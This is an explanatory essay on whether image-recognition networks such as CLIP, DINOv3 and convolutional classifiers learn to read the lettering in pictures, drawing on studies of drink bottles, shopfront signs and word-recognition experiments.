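# Whether an Image Recognizer Must Learn to Read Text, and What That Shows About What Vision Models Learn

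## Pictures that only their words identify

A bottle of root beer and a bottle of birch beer can have the same shape and colour, so a person has to read the labels to tell them apart. An image recognizer is a neural network trained to assign a picture to a category or to match it with a description. It has a photograph of the same bottles to work from, but nobody tells it that letters exist. It is trained on pictures, sometimes with category names or captions attached, by a procedure that makes good answers more likely. The question is whether this training is enough to make a network learn to read and, if so, what kind of reading it learns.

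Such pictures are common enough to matter. *Integrating Scene Text and Visual Appearance for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses 18,488 photographs of drinks from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, divided into 20 categories that include root beer, birch beer, cream soda and sarsaparilla. Many of the bottles look nearly alike, the resolution is low, and the typefaces are often odd. The paper also uses 24,255 pictures of business premises in 28 categories, where a pawnshop and a dry cleaner can occupy similar buildings and differ mainly in their signs. ImageNet also includes a picture of a featureless container that can be identified as face powder only by its lettering.

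Writing also appears in ordinary pictures. *MultiModal Code-Switching* (2026) used Google's Gemini-3-Pro to check 500 random cut-outs of objects from each of several picture collections. Depending on the collection, between 10.0% and 30.8% of the cut-outs contained legible text. These figures are rough because a model did the counting, and other collections may differ. Even at the lower rate, a network trained on a million pictures would be shown writing in 100,000 of them.

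Reading is also a good test case for studying what a network learns that nobody set out to teach it. People know what there is to know about a printed word (its letters, their order and what it refers to), so they can check how much of this a network has learned. It is much harder to check what a network has learned about chairs.

### From pixels to representations

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied a network that takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers in all. The network was a near copy of AlexNet, the 2012 system whose success on ImageNet began the current era of image recognition.

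The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple step, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. AlexNet has about 60 million adjustable weights.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network processes some pictures, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times with new pictures. Nobody writes rules for recognizing bottles or the letter B. If a unit comes to respond to a pattern, the usual explanation is that responding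 to it helped lower the loss.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, in which each early unit processes a small window of the picture. Each filter, a set of weights applied at every position, produces a grid of activations called a channel, which shows where in the picture the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers combine the channels of earlier ones to respond to larger and more complicated things. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues examined, the fifth convolutional layer had 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid. Channel 151 responded to faces, including those of humans, a cat and a lion, in different sizes, poses and lighting. ImageNet's contest has no category for faces or text, yet the researchers also found text detectors in the fourth and fifth layers. They attributed this to faces and text being useful partial information for deciding among the categories that do exist. These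 text detectors respond to the presence of writing and need not distinguish one word from another.

Near the end of the network, the whole picture has become a single list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. In the system that Bai and colleagues built, this list had 1,024 entries. Researchers can treat the list as an arrow in a space of 1,024 dimensions and compare two pictures by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The arrows for pictures of similar things should point in similar directions. The question about the bottles is then whether the arrows for root beer and birch beer point in different directions, and whether the lettering causes the difference.

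Many newer recognizers are vision transformers, which handle the picture differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took an architecture that other researchers had designed for language and fed it pieces of pictures in place of words. The network works in these steps:

1. It cuts the picture into square patches. A picture 224 pixels on a side, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 of them.
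2. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second list that marks the patch's position. It also puts one extra list, the class token, at the front of the sequence.
3. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every list with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weighting. The "Base" model has 12 layers with 12 heads apiece.
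4. The final state of the class token serves as the representation of the picture.

A convolutional network has some facts about pictures built in. Its units process neighbouring pixels together, and a pattern that moves across the picture produces the same response in a new place. A vision transformer has much less of this built in. Its attention spans the whole picture from the first layer, and it has to learn from data how the patches are positioned relative to one another. This matters for reading because a printed word may stretch over several patches, which makes the order of its letters a relation between patches. With less built in, transformers need more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained them on ImageNet's 1.3 million contest pictures without strong countermeasures against overfitting, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar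 size. Transformers trained on 14 to 300 million pictures matched or outperformed the convolutional networks.

### Labels, captions, or pictures alone

The architecture leaves open what the network should produce, and here there are three main traditions.

The oldest approach uses category labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the collection that made this approach dominant. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures under 21,841 concepts. Its annual contest used 1,000 categories. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and crowd workers checked them by hand. In the classification task, each photograph has exactly one label. A network trained on these labels turns its representation of a photograph into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category, and training raises the probability of the correct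 category.

A label-trained network receives each label only as a position in a list, so renaming category 12 from "robin" to "xqz" would not change its training. The training pictures may contain thousands of words, but nothing in the training links the letters on a bottle to the letters of the category's name.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet together with their accompanying text. One part of CLIP turns a picture into a representation, and the other turns a piece of text into a representation of the same length. The researchers first tried training a network to predict a caption word by word, but it learned slowly because people write all sorts of things next to a picture. They gave CLIP the easier task of picking out the caption that belongs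 to the picture.

Each training step takes a batch of N pictures and their N captions. The network computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption, N × N values in all, and multiplies them by an adjustable scale. Call the result for picture i and caption j s(i, j). The loss for picture i is then

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

which is small only when the picture lies much closer to its own caption than to the rest. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption over all the pictures. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every step involved about a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 were right. In a crowd of that size, a caption that repeats the name printed on a bottle is easier to find for a network that can make use of the print.

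A caption-trained network also needs no fixed list of categories. To sort drinks, a user writes out the candidate names, has CLIP turn each into a representation, and picks the name whose representation is closest to the picture's. Radford and colleagues trained five convolutional versions of CLIP and three vision transformers on captioned images. They listed OCR, the transcription of text in images, among the abilities CLIP learned during training.

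The third approach trains on pictures alone, without labels or captions. Its best-known examples are Meta's DINO family, and Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe the current member in *DINOv3*. They started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion of them to cover subjects evenly. They also added some existing research collections, including ImageNet, and more pictures that resembled those in chosen reference collections. The largest DINOv3 model is a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters.

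No answers are supplied, so the training task has to come from the pictures themselves. The program cuts two large and eight small crops from each picture. Two copies of the network process them: a "student", whose weights training adjusts directly, and a "teacher", whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The first term of the loss pushes the student's output for one crop towards the teacher's output for another crop of the same picture. For the second term, the program hides some patches from the student, which must reproduce the teacher's representations of them. A third, smaller term spreads out the representations of different pictures so that they don't all end up the same.

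This training scheme never tells the network what anything in an image is called. If one crop shows half a label and another shows the whole bottle, the training encourages the network to predict the whole from the half, which is about as close as it comes to teaching reading. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two largest DINOv3 models nevertheless place printed words near others of related meaning. One might reasonably expect a network trained only on images to learn no more than what words look like. The paper concludes that a network can acquire abilities its training never explicitly targets, provided the relevant structure is in the data.

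### Software that learns from transcriptions

Optical character recognition (OCR) software is built to transcribe the text in an image. Unlike image recognizers, it is trained on pictures that each come with the text they contain. One current system, DeepSeek-OCR, learned from about 30 million PDF pages and about 20 million photographs of everyday scenes, half with Chinese text and half with English, according to *UniVL* (2026), a project that reuses part of the system. Another OCR program supplied the transcriptions for the photographs. The pages and photographs made up roughly 70% of the training mix. *LightOnOCR* (2026) presents a smaller system of about a billion parameters. A vision transformer processes the page, and a small connecting network passes its output to a language model, which writes out the page's text in reading order.

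Training corrects an OCR system when it mistakes "birch" for "birth". It corrects an image recognizer only for wrong categories or matches, so the recognizer can misread every word in its training pictures without penalty if it gets those right.

Conventional object recognition named the object without using the text on it, as *Label or Message* (2020) notes, partly because finding and reading text in photographs remained difficult until the mid-2010s. Researchers who wanted to use the text added a separate system to read it. Bai and colleagues, for example, used one program to find words in the picture and another to recognize them. They then looked up each word in a table of word representations derived from text, and combined the result with the output of an ordinary convolutional network. This design makes sense if the convolutional network can't use the words by itself. But according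 to *Multi Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene Text Based Fine Grained Image Classification* (2021), an earlier network for classifying storefronts had learned to focus on the text in the scene without a separate reading system.

### What a correct answer leaves open

The bottles illustrate the basic difficulty of interpretability research, which tries to establish what goes on inside trained networks. A network that correctly answers "root beer" may have used the letters, the colour of the cap or the shelf in the background. It may also have recognised the label as a pattern, the way people recognise a logo whose script they can't read. As long as these cues occur together, the answer and the score are the same whichever one the network used.

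A better score doesn't show whether a network has learned to read. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), researchers reported a network with an error rate of 4.94% on the ImageNet contest, against 5.1% for a well-prepared human annotator. (An error here means that the right category was missing from the five best guesses.) They warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. A person will also read the label on the container of face powder, while a network with a similar error rate may reach its answers in quite a different way.

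Looking inside the network can also mislead. A common method is to collect the pictures that activate a channel most strongly and look for what they share. Yosinski and colleagues examined a channel whose top nine pictures suggested that it detected dog faces. When they pointed a camera at a real scene, the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket, though none of the nine pictures contained flowers. A supposed text detector could likewise respond to railings or a row of windows as readily as to print.

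A more reliable test is to change only the words on the label, for example by printing "birch beer" on the root beer bottle, and see whether the network's answer changes. If it does, the label mattered, though the network may have recognized it as a familiar shape without identifying any letters.

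## What it means for a network to read

A network can use the lettering on a label in several ways, and hardly anyone would call all of them reading. Four levels cover most of the evidence:

1. Text detection is registering that part of a picture contains writing, without telling one word from another. All words get roughly the same response, which differs from the response to a blank wall. The storefront network that learned to focus on signs had at least this ability.
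2. Word-shape recognition is responding to a particular printed word as a familiar visual pattern. A network at this level can tell apart words that were common in its training pictures, in roughly the styles they came in.
3. Spelling-based reading is identifying a word from its letters and their order. One word in two fonts gets more similar responses than two words in one font, and this holds even for words that never appeared in training.
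4. Reading for meaning is representing a printed word near related words or near pictures of what it names. "Torch" then lies close to "flashlight", although the two look nothing alike.

An experimenter can distinguish text detection, word-shape recognition and spelling-based reading by altering the printed word and checking whether the network's response changes. One alteration is to replace the word with a pseudoword, a made-up string that looks like a word, such as "brimp".

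| Change to the printed word | Text detection | Word-shape recognition | Spelling-based reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur it until the letters merge | Mostly holds | May hold, if outline and colours are distinctive | Fails |
| Swap it for another familiar word | No change | Changes | Changes |
| Set it in an unfamiliar font | No change | Weakens or fails | Holds |
| Use an unseen word or a pseudoword | Same as for any writing | No specific response | A distinct response to each string |
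| Scramble its letters | No change | Depends on how much of the outline survives | Changes, perhaps only slightly for middle letters |

Text detection needs its own control to rule out units that respond to any fine, busy pattern. Gjølbye and colleagues paired every picture of a word with a second picture that had the same background but a textured patch in place of the word. They made the patch by mathematically scrambling the lettering, and it filled the same box. If the network responds differently to the two pictures, it is sensitive to whether the letters are intact.

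The main way to tell whether a network has learned spelling or only word shapes is to test it on new fonts and new words. New fonts alone are not quite enough, since a network that memorized a word in fifty fonts could recognize it in a similar fifty-first. Success with pseudowords is harder to attribute to memorization because few or none of them occur in the training pictures. A pseudoword belongs to no category, so the experimenter can't test whether the network labels it correctly, but can check whether the network represents "brimp" in one typeface as more similar to "brimp" in another than to "bremp" in the same one.

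Tests of letter order that scramble a word are easy to misinterpret, because people read jumbled words with little trouble. Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, built a purely visual model in which units tuned to letter shapes respond to a string by adding up their responses to its letters. The model could explain people's performance at visual search and their responses to jumbled words. So a network that still answers "root beer" to "root bere" may be doing about as well as a human reader. Pairs such as "form" and "from" are a fairer test, because both orders spell a word and the network has to tell them apart.

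Tests of reading for meaning instead compare how close words lie to each other in the network's representation. The usual method checks whether a word is closer to a synonym or to a lookalike, such as whether "torch" is closer to "flashlight" or "touch". Gjølbye and colleagues used 150 such triples, and the lookalikes tended to be closer in every vision model they tested. This doesn't rule out knowledge of meaning, since a representation can carry both kinds of similarity at once. In a CLIP model, the synonym was among the ten nearest neighbours for 20% of the words, compared with under 1% in an untrained network.

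### Logos, new brands and foreign signs

If two letters in the Pepsi logo are swapped so that it spells "Pespi", with the colours and typeface unchanged, a network that recognizes the logo as a pattern will probably still label it "Pepsi", since nearly all of the pattern is intact. Many people who can spell would make the same mistake, so this label doesn't show that the network can't read. A more informative test is to print both strings in several plain fonts and compare the network's representations of them. If the representations of the "Pespi" images are close together and separate from those of the "Pepsi" images, the network encodes the order of the letters, whatever label it gives. If it recognizes neither string in plain type, it had learned to recognize the logo but not the word.

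Suppose a new soft drink called Veltora did not appear in the network's training images. Word-shape recognition doesn't help because there is no familiar shape to match. A network that reads by spelling could distinguish "Veltora" from "Veltona" and recognize the name on another bottle in different lettering. But neither the network nor a person could tell from the name alone that Veltora is a soft drink, so a network that puts the bottle in the wrong category may still have identified every letter correctly.

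A reader can also fail to recognize a familiar word because it is in an unknown script. An English speaker who doesn't know the Georgian alphabet can't pick out the word "pharmacy" written in it. Spelling-based reading is specific to a script, so a network that has learned it for the Latin alphabet may still only be able to detect Georgian text. Memorizing signs isn't limited in this way, because one shape is about as easy to memorize as another. A network can therefore recognize a few Georgian signs without having learned the Georgian alphabet.

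A traveller in Tbilisi who doesn't know the language or any of its letters can still learn which sign means "pharmacy" and think of medicine on seeing it. By the definition above, this is reading for meaning, since the printed word leads to what it names. Meaning can attach to a memorized shape as well as to a spelling, so the levels of reading don't have to be reached in order. To find out what the traveller relies on, one can cover the green cross beside the sign, write the word by hand, or show another word made of the same letters. An experimenter who finds that a network places printed words near related ones has to run the same kind of checks before concluding that the network can spell.

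### Why similar spellings prove little

A network can represent "torch" and "touch" as similar without identifying the four letters they share. In the same font and position, the two words are nearly the same picture, because most of the ink falls in almost the same place.

Gjølbye and colleagues measured the effect of this overlap alone. They took 150 pairs of words that differ by one edit (one letter added, removed or replaced) and counted how often a word's partner was among its ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560 candidates. By chance this would happen 0.6% of the time. With an untrained vision transformer, whose weights were random, it happened for 33% of the words.

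This is because in 135 of the 150 pairs, one letter replaces another and the rest stay roughly where they were. The researchers also tested plurals and base forms, such as "roads" for "road" and "appear" for "disappear". "Road" and "roads" are as close in spelling as "torch" and "touch", but the extra letter widens the word, and every letter shifts because the researchers centred all their words. On these pairs, the untrained network's score fell to 5%. A large network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures showed a similar drop, from 55% to 9%.

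CLIP-B, a caption-trained model, scored 85% on the one-edit pairs and 99% on the plurals and base forms. Overlapping pixels can't account for these scores, so the model has some knowledge of word form that holds when the letters shift position. That knowledge may still fall short of spelling-based reading. The researchers averaged each word over the same six fonts, so the scores don't show whether the model represents a word similarly in different fonts. They also used pseudowords only as extra candidates and never looked up the pseudowords' own neighbours.

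The same measurements separate knowledge of form from knowledge of meaning. SigLIP2-B, another caption-trained model, found a word's plural or base form every time but placed a capital among its country's ten nearest neighbours only 18% of the time. CLIP-B did so for 55% of countries but scored slightly lower on word forms. A high score on word forms is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what words refer to.

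### Retraining an object recognizer on words

A convolutional network can learn a code for spelling if its training requires one. In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) retrained an object-recognition network on written words to model how the human brain learns to read. The design is described in *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021), a summary from CEA, the French research organization where part of the team works. The network had a standard architecture with no parts designed for reading. It first learned to identify pictures of objects and scenes, then 1,000 written words of different lengths, in varying positions, sizes, fonts and letter cases. In one version, all the units of a late layer fed the word outputs, while in the other only some did, to imitate a brain region with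 preexisting connections to the language areas.

The network came to represent words with a limited set of units that responded selectively to writing. When the researchers disabled these units, the network lost accuracy especially on words. Some units responded to a particular letter at a particular position from the start or end of a word, and others to pairs of letters. Spelling-based reading needs this sort of information, and the network learned it from training labels that named only whole words.

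The variation in the pictures presumably made memorizing one shape for each of the 1,000 words a poor solution. "RAGE" and "rage" have few pixels in common, and detecting letters helps a network a lot when it has to give both the same answer in many fonts and sizes.

Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, worked out how such a network keeps track of letter order. They used CORnet-Z, a convolutional network whose layers roughly correspond to visual areas of the primate brain. All copies of the network first learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The "literate" copies then also learned 1,000 words, while the "illiterate" ones spent the same amount of training on ImageNet alone. On test words that varied in case, font, place and size, the literate networks reached 88.2% accuracy for French, 87.5% for English and 92.2% for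 Chinese. Their accuracy on objects fell slightly, from 36.8% to 36.4%. The words were easier to recognize than the objects partly because they appeared on plain backgrounds. In the next-to-last layer, the number of units that responded more strongly to writing than to faces and objects rose from about 4 to between 40 and 100.

The researchers tested each of these units with the letter that activated it most (o) and the letter that activated it least (x). They made the strings oxxx, xoxx, xxox and xxxo and showed each one at five places in the picture, for 20 images in all. A unit tied to a spot in the picture responds whenever the o lands on that spot, whichever string it belongs to. A unit tied to the letter's position within the word responds to one string, such as xoxx, at all five places and to none of the other strings. In the first layer, every word-preferring unit was tied to a spot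 in the picture. In the next-to-last layer, only 3.4% were, and 83.1% were tied to the letter's position within the word.

Some units respond to a letter's position in a word, such as second, although nothing in the network counts letters. Agrawal and Dehaene traced this ability to blank space. Some units in the early layers respond to a letter with a gap beside it, a combination the paper calls a space bigram. A letter with a gap on its left is normally the first in its word, and one with a gap on its right is normally the last. To check that the units relied on gaps, the researchers put spaces between the letters. A second-layer unit that had responded to a J at the start of a word now responded to a J after any gap, even in the middle of the string.

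Units in the fourth layer combine several of these gap detectors with detectors for letter shapes, and they still tracked the true first letter in spaced-out strings. Letter detectors excite the units for middle letters and gap detectors inhibit them, so these units respond little to a letter at either end of the word.

This scheme makes position precise at the ends of a word and blurry in the middle. It predicts that in the scrambling test, swapping two middle letters should change a network's response less than moving the first or last letter. Human readers show the same pattern. A network that responds to "Pespi" much as it does to "Pepsi", but differently to "Eppsi", would fit this prediction.

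Training in one script helped only partly with others. The English-trained network had more units selective for Malayalam writing than for Chinese, presumably because English and Malayalam both use rounded symbols. Agrawal and Dehaene point out that a unit selective for the letter O might also respond to a ball. The pattern across many units identifies a word, and none of those units needs to respond only to letters.

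In the earlier network of Hannagan and colleagues, a formula fitted to the units' responses to whole words was less accurate on groups of four letters, less accurate still on pairs, and least accurate on single letters. Agrawal and Dehaene take this as a sign that such networks encode not just letters but also the statistics of whole words, so some word-shape recognition may be mixed in with the spelling.

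Both experiments are limited as evidence on whether an image recognizer must learn to read, because they trained the networks to do so. The networks had to tell 1,000 words apart to answer correctly. The experiments show that an ordinary convolutional network has room for a spelling code, with almost no loss of its other abilities. They give no reason to expect that training on photographs and category labels would produce such a code, and the illiterate copies had only about four units that responded preferentially to writing.

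### Texture or word

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, are the networks most likely to read for meaning. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, asked whether these models represent what a printed word means or mainly what it looks like. They built a dataset of paired synonyms, which share a meaning but look different, and paired paronyms, which look alike but differ in meaning. They then examined how these pairs were represented across the models' layers.

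One of Wang and Ma's measures was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of representations varies. (Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of one, even though locating each point in a room takes three numbers.) In the later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and the models became better at separating words by meaning, but most of this improvement came from distinguishing the words' forms more sharply. Clear separation by meaning appeared only in the final block of layers. Wang and Ma conclude that most layers treat words as visual textures. They also report that further training of the final block alone made the models more robust to typographic attacks, in which someone places a misleading written word in a scene.

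The comparison sets form against meaning, so "texture" covers both word-shape recognition and spelling-based reading, and the result doesn't show which of them the early layers perform. Users of a model work with its final representation, and if meaning is present there, it can affect the answer even if it appears only in the late layers.

Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, compared form and meaning in a different way. They used an image generator to make two pictures for each of 3,000 captions, one of the scene the caption describes and one of the caption itself as writing, in varied fonts, colours and positions. Then they tested CLIP models they had trained themselves. Given the picture of the writing, the models ranked the matching caption first more than 70% of the time, but ranked the matching scene first less than 10% of the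 time. A larger model ranked the matching scene first about 20% of the time.

Park and colleagues warn that a model might reach the 70% by spotting one distinctive word in the caption, so the score is weaker evidence of spelling-based reading than it looks. The low score for scenes doesn't rule out that a model encodes the meaning of the writing. CLIP's training compares pictures with text, never with other pictures, so a model could encode that meaning and still place the writing some distance from the scene. Even so, these results agree with Wang and Ma's finding that such models handle the form of printed words much better than their meaning.

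### Whether all four levels count as reading

Many people would say that only spelling-based reading and reading for meaning count as reading. Someone who can find the writing on a Georgian shopfront, or who recognizes the Coca-Cola logo in Arabic lettering, isn't reading Georgian or Arabic. If detecting text counted, a researcher could say that a network reads because one of its channels responds to print, and most listeners would think the network could do much more than that.

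The objection is right that "reading" is the wrong word when the evidence supports only text detection or word-shape recognition, and it's better to use those names. But the account still has to include both abilities. Word-shape recognition is enough to tell root beer from birch beer if the training pictures contained plenty of both labels, and it can also mislead a network when a familiar word appears in the wrong picture. It is also hard in practice to tell where word-shape recognition ends and reading begins. Hannagan and colleagues gave their network a task that it could in principle have solved by memorizing shapes, yet they found units for letters and their positions.

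One could also argue that recognizing spelling without understanding meaning isn't reading. Baboons can learn to tell words from pseudowords by spelling alone, as Agrawal and Dehaene note. *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* reports that six baboons were right 71% to 80% of the time after 43,000 to 61,000 trials each, with between 81 and 308 words in the training set. Convolutional networks trained for comparison scored between 68% and 92%, and their next-to-last layers contained units selective for letters, pairs of letters and groups of three. Few people would say that the baboons were reading English, but they had learned something about how English words are spelled. A network that had learned as much from photographs of bottles would have gone well beyond recognizing logos.

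## Whether recognizing a labelled bottle requires reading the label

People who say that an image recognizer must read the label on a bottle can mean three things. They may mean that only the lettering distinguishes root beer from birch beer, so no recognizer, human or machine, could tell them apart without it. They may be predicting that a network trained on enough bottles will learn to read. Or they may mean that a good recognizer ought to read, whether or not existing networks do.

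Whether recognizing a bottle requires reading its label, whether a network learns to read the label, and whether reading it is desirable are separate questions. Even if only the lettering separates two bottles, a network may fail to learn the lettering and go on confusing them. A network may also learn to use the word "Pepsi" when the colours of the can would have been enough.

The prediction about training bears most directly on what vision models learn. The argument for it has four premises:

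1. Some categories differ only in their text.
2. The text is legible at the size at which the network receives the picture.
3. Training favours any feature that lowers the error.
4. No easier cue does the job.

If all four are true, training should teach the network to tell the printed words apart, though it might use their shapes rather than their spelling. How strongly training favors this ability depends on how many pictures are involved.

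### The cost of not reading

Suppose that a share q of the pictures belongs to groups of k equally likely categories that only text separates, and that the network recognizes everything else perfectly. Within such a group, a network that ignores text can only guess, so it is right one time in k. Its overall accuracy is at most

(1 − q) + q/k = 1 − q(1 − 1/k)

The usual loss for category labels is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. Within a group of k categories, a network that cannot read does best by giving each category a probability of 1/k, which results in a loss of ln k per picture. A network that reads perfectly has zero loss. If a fraction q of all pictures belong to such groups, reading lowers the average loss by q ln k.

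In a general collection where 2% of the pictures belong to look-alike pairs (q = 0.02, k = 2), a network that ignores text can reach 99% accuracy, and learning to read would lower its average loss by only 0.014. In a catalogue of 20 bottles that differ only in their labels (q = 1, k = 20), the same network can't exceed 5% accuracy, and learning to read would lower its average loss by 3.0, over 200 times as much.

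A network in training usually has plenty of other errors to reduce. If its average loss is 0.8, lowering it by 0.014 is an improvement of less than 2%, and getting slightly better at telling dog breeds apart could lower it more. Reading also helps less if one category in a group is much more common than the others. If nine out of ten bottles in a pair of categories are root beer, a non-reader that always guesses root beer is right 90% of the time, and reading lowers the loss by 0.33 per picture from that pair instead of 0.69.

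### How many objects carry their own names

*Label or Message* used OCR software to count the words on objects in about 1.7 million photographs, which gives an idea of how often text could help. People had already drawn boxes around objects of 600 kinds in these photographs, and a word counted as belonging to an object if the word's box lay entirely inside the object's box. Only about 50 kinds of object averaged one word or more, and most of the rest averaged between 0.01 and 0.5. Whiteboards, posters and scoreboards had the most words, and bottles came 39th. Ears, bees and hippopotamuses were near the bottom. The number of OCR mistakes is unknown because the photographs came without correct transcriptions, but the difference between manufactured and natural things is too large to be an artefact of these mistakes.

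Recognizing an object with a word on it doesn't necessarily require reading the word. Most of the words that the software found on stop signs were "stop", yet a red octagon is easy to recognize without it. The first premise holds only if the word distinguishes the object from something that otherwise looks the same, which is much rarer. Whether the word is needed also depends on the photograph. *Label or Message* gives the example of a school bus that is partly hidden, so that what remains could be a train. The word "school" then identifies it as a bus, although buses and trains differ in more than their text.

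So q is probably small for a general collection of photographs and large for photographs of packaged goods. For a network trained on both, q is an average of the two.

### Letters five pixels wide

Bai and colleagues shrank each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels for their image network. A label that takes up a quarter of the picture's width is then 56 pixels wide, which leaves fewer than five pixels of width for each of the 12 letters in "sarsaparilla". Simple electronic displays can form readable letters five dots wide, but those letters have sharp edges and no glare, and they don't curve around a bottle. In many photographs, the network can't use the words, even if reading them would help.

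In *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, Maminta and Atienza (2026) found little sign that larger pictures help models recognize groceries, though they should help if small print were the main obstacle. Caption-trained models had to match photographs of groceries with written descriptions of 409 products. One large model ranked the correct description first for 70.1% of the photographs at 384 pixels on a side and 70.0% at 512. An older CLIP model did so for 56.8% at 224 pixels and 56.1% at 336. Maminta and Atienza hypothesize that at high resolution the models respond too much to noise, such as traces of image compression. Alternatively, the names may already have been legible in the smaller pictures, since every photograph showed the front of the package.

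### What training will settle for

Training adjusts weights in small steps, so a feature is easy to learn if a crude version of it already helps. Even crude reading helps, because a unit that responds slightly more to an initial B than to an initial R makes birch beer a little easier to tell from root beer. Further training can build on that unit.

But other cues also lower the loss, and some of them don't carry over to new pictures. The Drink Bottle dataset that Bai and colleagues used has about 924 pictures per category on average, two-thirds of them for training. With some 600 pictures of sarsaparilla, a network can reduce its training error considerably by memorizing backgrounds, particular bottles or the logos of a few brands. Training gives it no extra reward for using the cue that a person would consider correct.

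The easiest cues are colour, the outline of the bottle and the pattern on the label, which are visible at low resolution and don't involve text. Where these fail, a recognizer can still use the lettering in several ways without spelling out the words. Root beer and birch beer differ in their first letter and in the length of their first word, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. Twenty bottles need only five yes-or-no clues to separate them, because five clues allow 32 combinations. If the list of brands is short and fixed, recognizing the overall shape of each word is also enough.

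Memorizing word shapes stops working when the list of words is open. There are 26⁵, or about 11.9 million, possible strings of five letters, and no network can memorize a shape for each one. It could distinguish them all with detectors for 26 letters in five positions, 130 in total. The advantage of spelling over word shapes therefore grows with the number of words the network must tell apart, and becomes decisive when some words were not in the training pictures. Supermarkets are close to this situation because new products and package designs appear daily, as Maminta and Atienza point out.

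A label-trained network has a fixed list of categories, and its training never requires it to recognize one that isn't on the list. The argument therefore gives less reason to expect spelling-based reading from it than from a network that has to match pictures with arbitrary descriptions. There is still some pressure to read, because "root beer" is one category with many brands, each of which prints the words in its own typeface. Similar variation led the network of Hannagan and colleagues to develop units for letters, although that network had 1,000 words to learn and far more examples of them than any photograph collection is likely to contain.

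### Experiments with drinks and shopfronts

Researchers started adding recognized words to object recognition when image features were much weaker than today's. In 2012, Karaoglu, van Gemert and Gevers tested this in *Object Reading* on about 2,000 photographs in eight categories, including airplanes, buildings and highways. Image features alone scored 0.779, OCR output alone 0.422, and the two together 0.816. Supplying the correct text locations raised the combined score to 0.839, so failing to find some of the words had lowered the score.

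The same three researchers later assembled Con-Text, the collection of business premises, which comes from ImageNet like the drinks. Bai and colleagues compared three networks on both collections:

- The image-only network was GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that had already trained on ImageNet and then trained further on the drinks or the shopfronts.
- The words-only network never processed the picture. It received the average of the word representations for whatever the OCR system had found.
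- The combined network received both. It gave each word a weight according to how well the word fitted the picture, so that on one barbershop nearly all the weight went to "barber" and almost none to "menus" or "room".

The scores are average precision, not accuracy. For each category, the researchers sorted all the test pictures by how strongly the network assigned them to it and computed

AP = Σₖ P(k) [R(k) − R(k − 1)]

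where P(k) is the share of the first k pictures that really belong to the category, and R(k) is the share of the category's pictures that are among those first k. A score of 100% means that every picture of the category came before all the others. A score of 98% for Pepsi doesn't mean that the network named 98% of the Pepsi bottles correctly.

The paper has two sets of results. In the rows with an asterisk, the researchers trained and tested the networks only on pictures in which the OCR system had found words, because the words-only network has nothing to work with elsewhere. On Con-Text, this was about 42% of the pictures. The other rows use all the pictures. These are some of the scores from the rows with an asterisk, in per cent:

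| Category | Image only | Words only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi | 98.1 | 76.5 | 98.0 |
| Guinness | 97.0 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| Coca-Cola | 94.8 | 34.1 | 96.1 |
| Root beer | 64.1 | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| Birch beer | 33.1 | 22.3 | 47.4 |
| Sarsaparilla | 29.5 | 18.6 | 48.9 |
| All 20 drinks | 65.4 | 45.0 | 74.5 |
| Dry cleaner | 50.6 | 87.1 | 96.1 |
| Pawnshop | 42.7 | 75.9 | 91.9 |
| All 28 businesses | 51.7 | 46.1 | 78.0 |

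On pictures with recognized words, the image-only network almost always identified Pepsi without using them, while adding the words raised the score for sarsaparilla by 19.4 points. The contrast is a little weaker but still clear across all pictures, where adding the words raised the score for Pepsi from 95.6 to 96.9 and for sarsaparilla from 41.1 to 57.8. Pepsi is a single brand with a consistent design, while sarsaparilla is a type of drink that many companies sell in different bottles.

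The sarsaparilla result counts against the premise that training favours any feature that lowers the error, at least if the premise means that the network will always learn such a feature. The image-only network received the same photographs, including the lettering, and could have lowered its loss by using the lettering better, but it did not.

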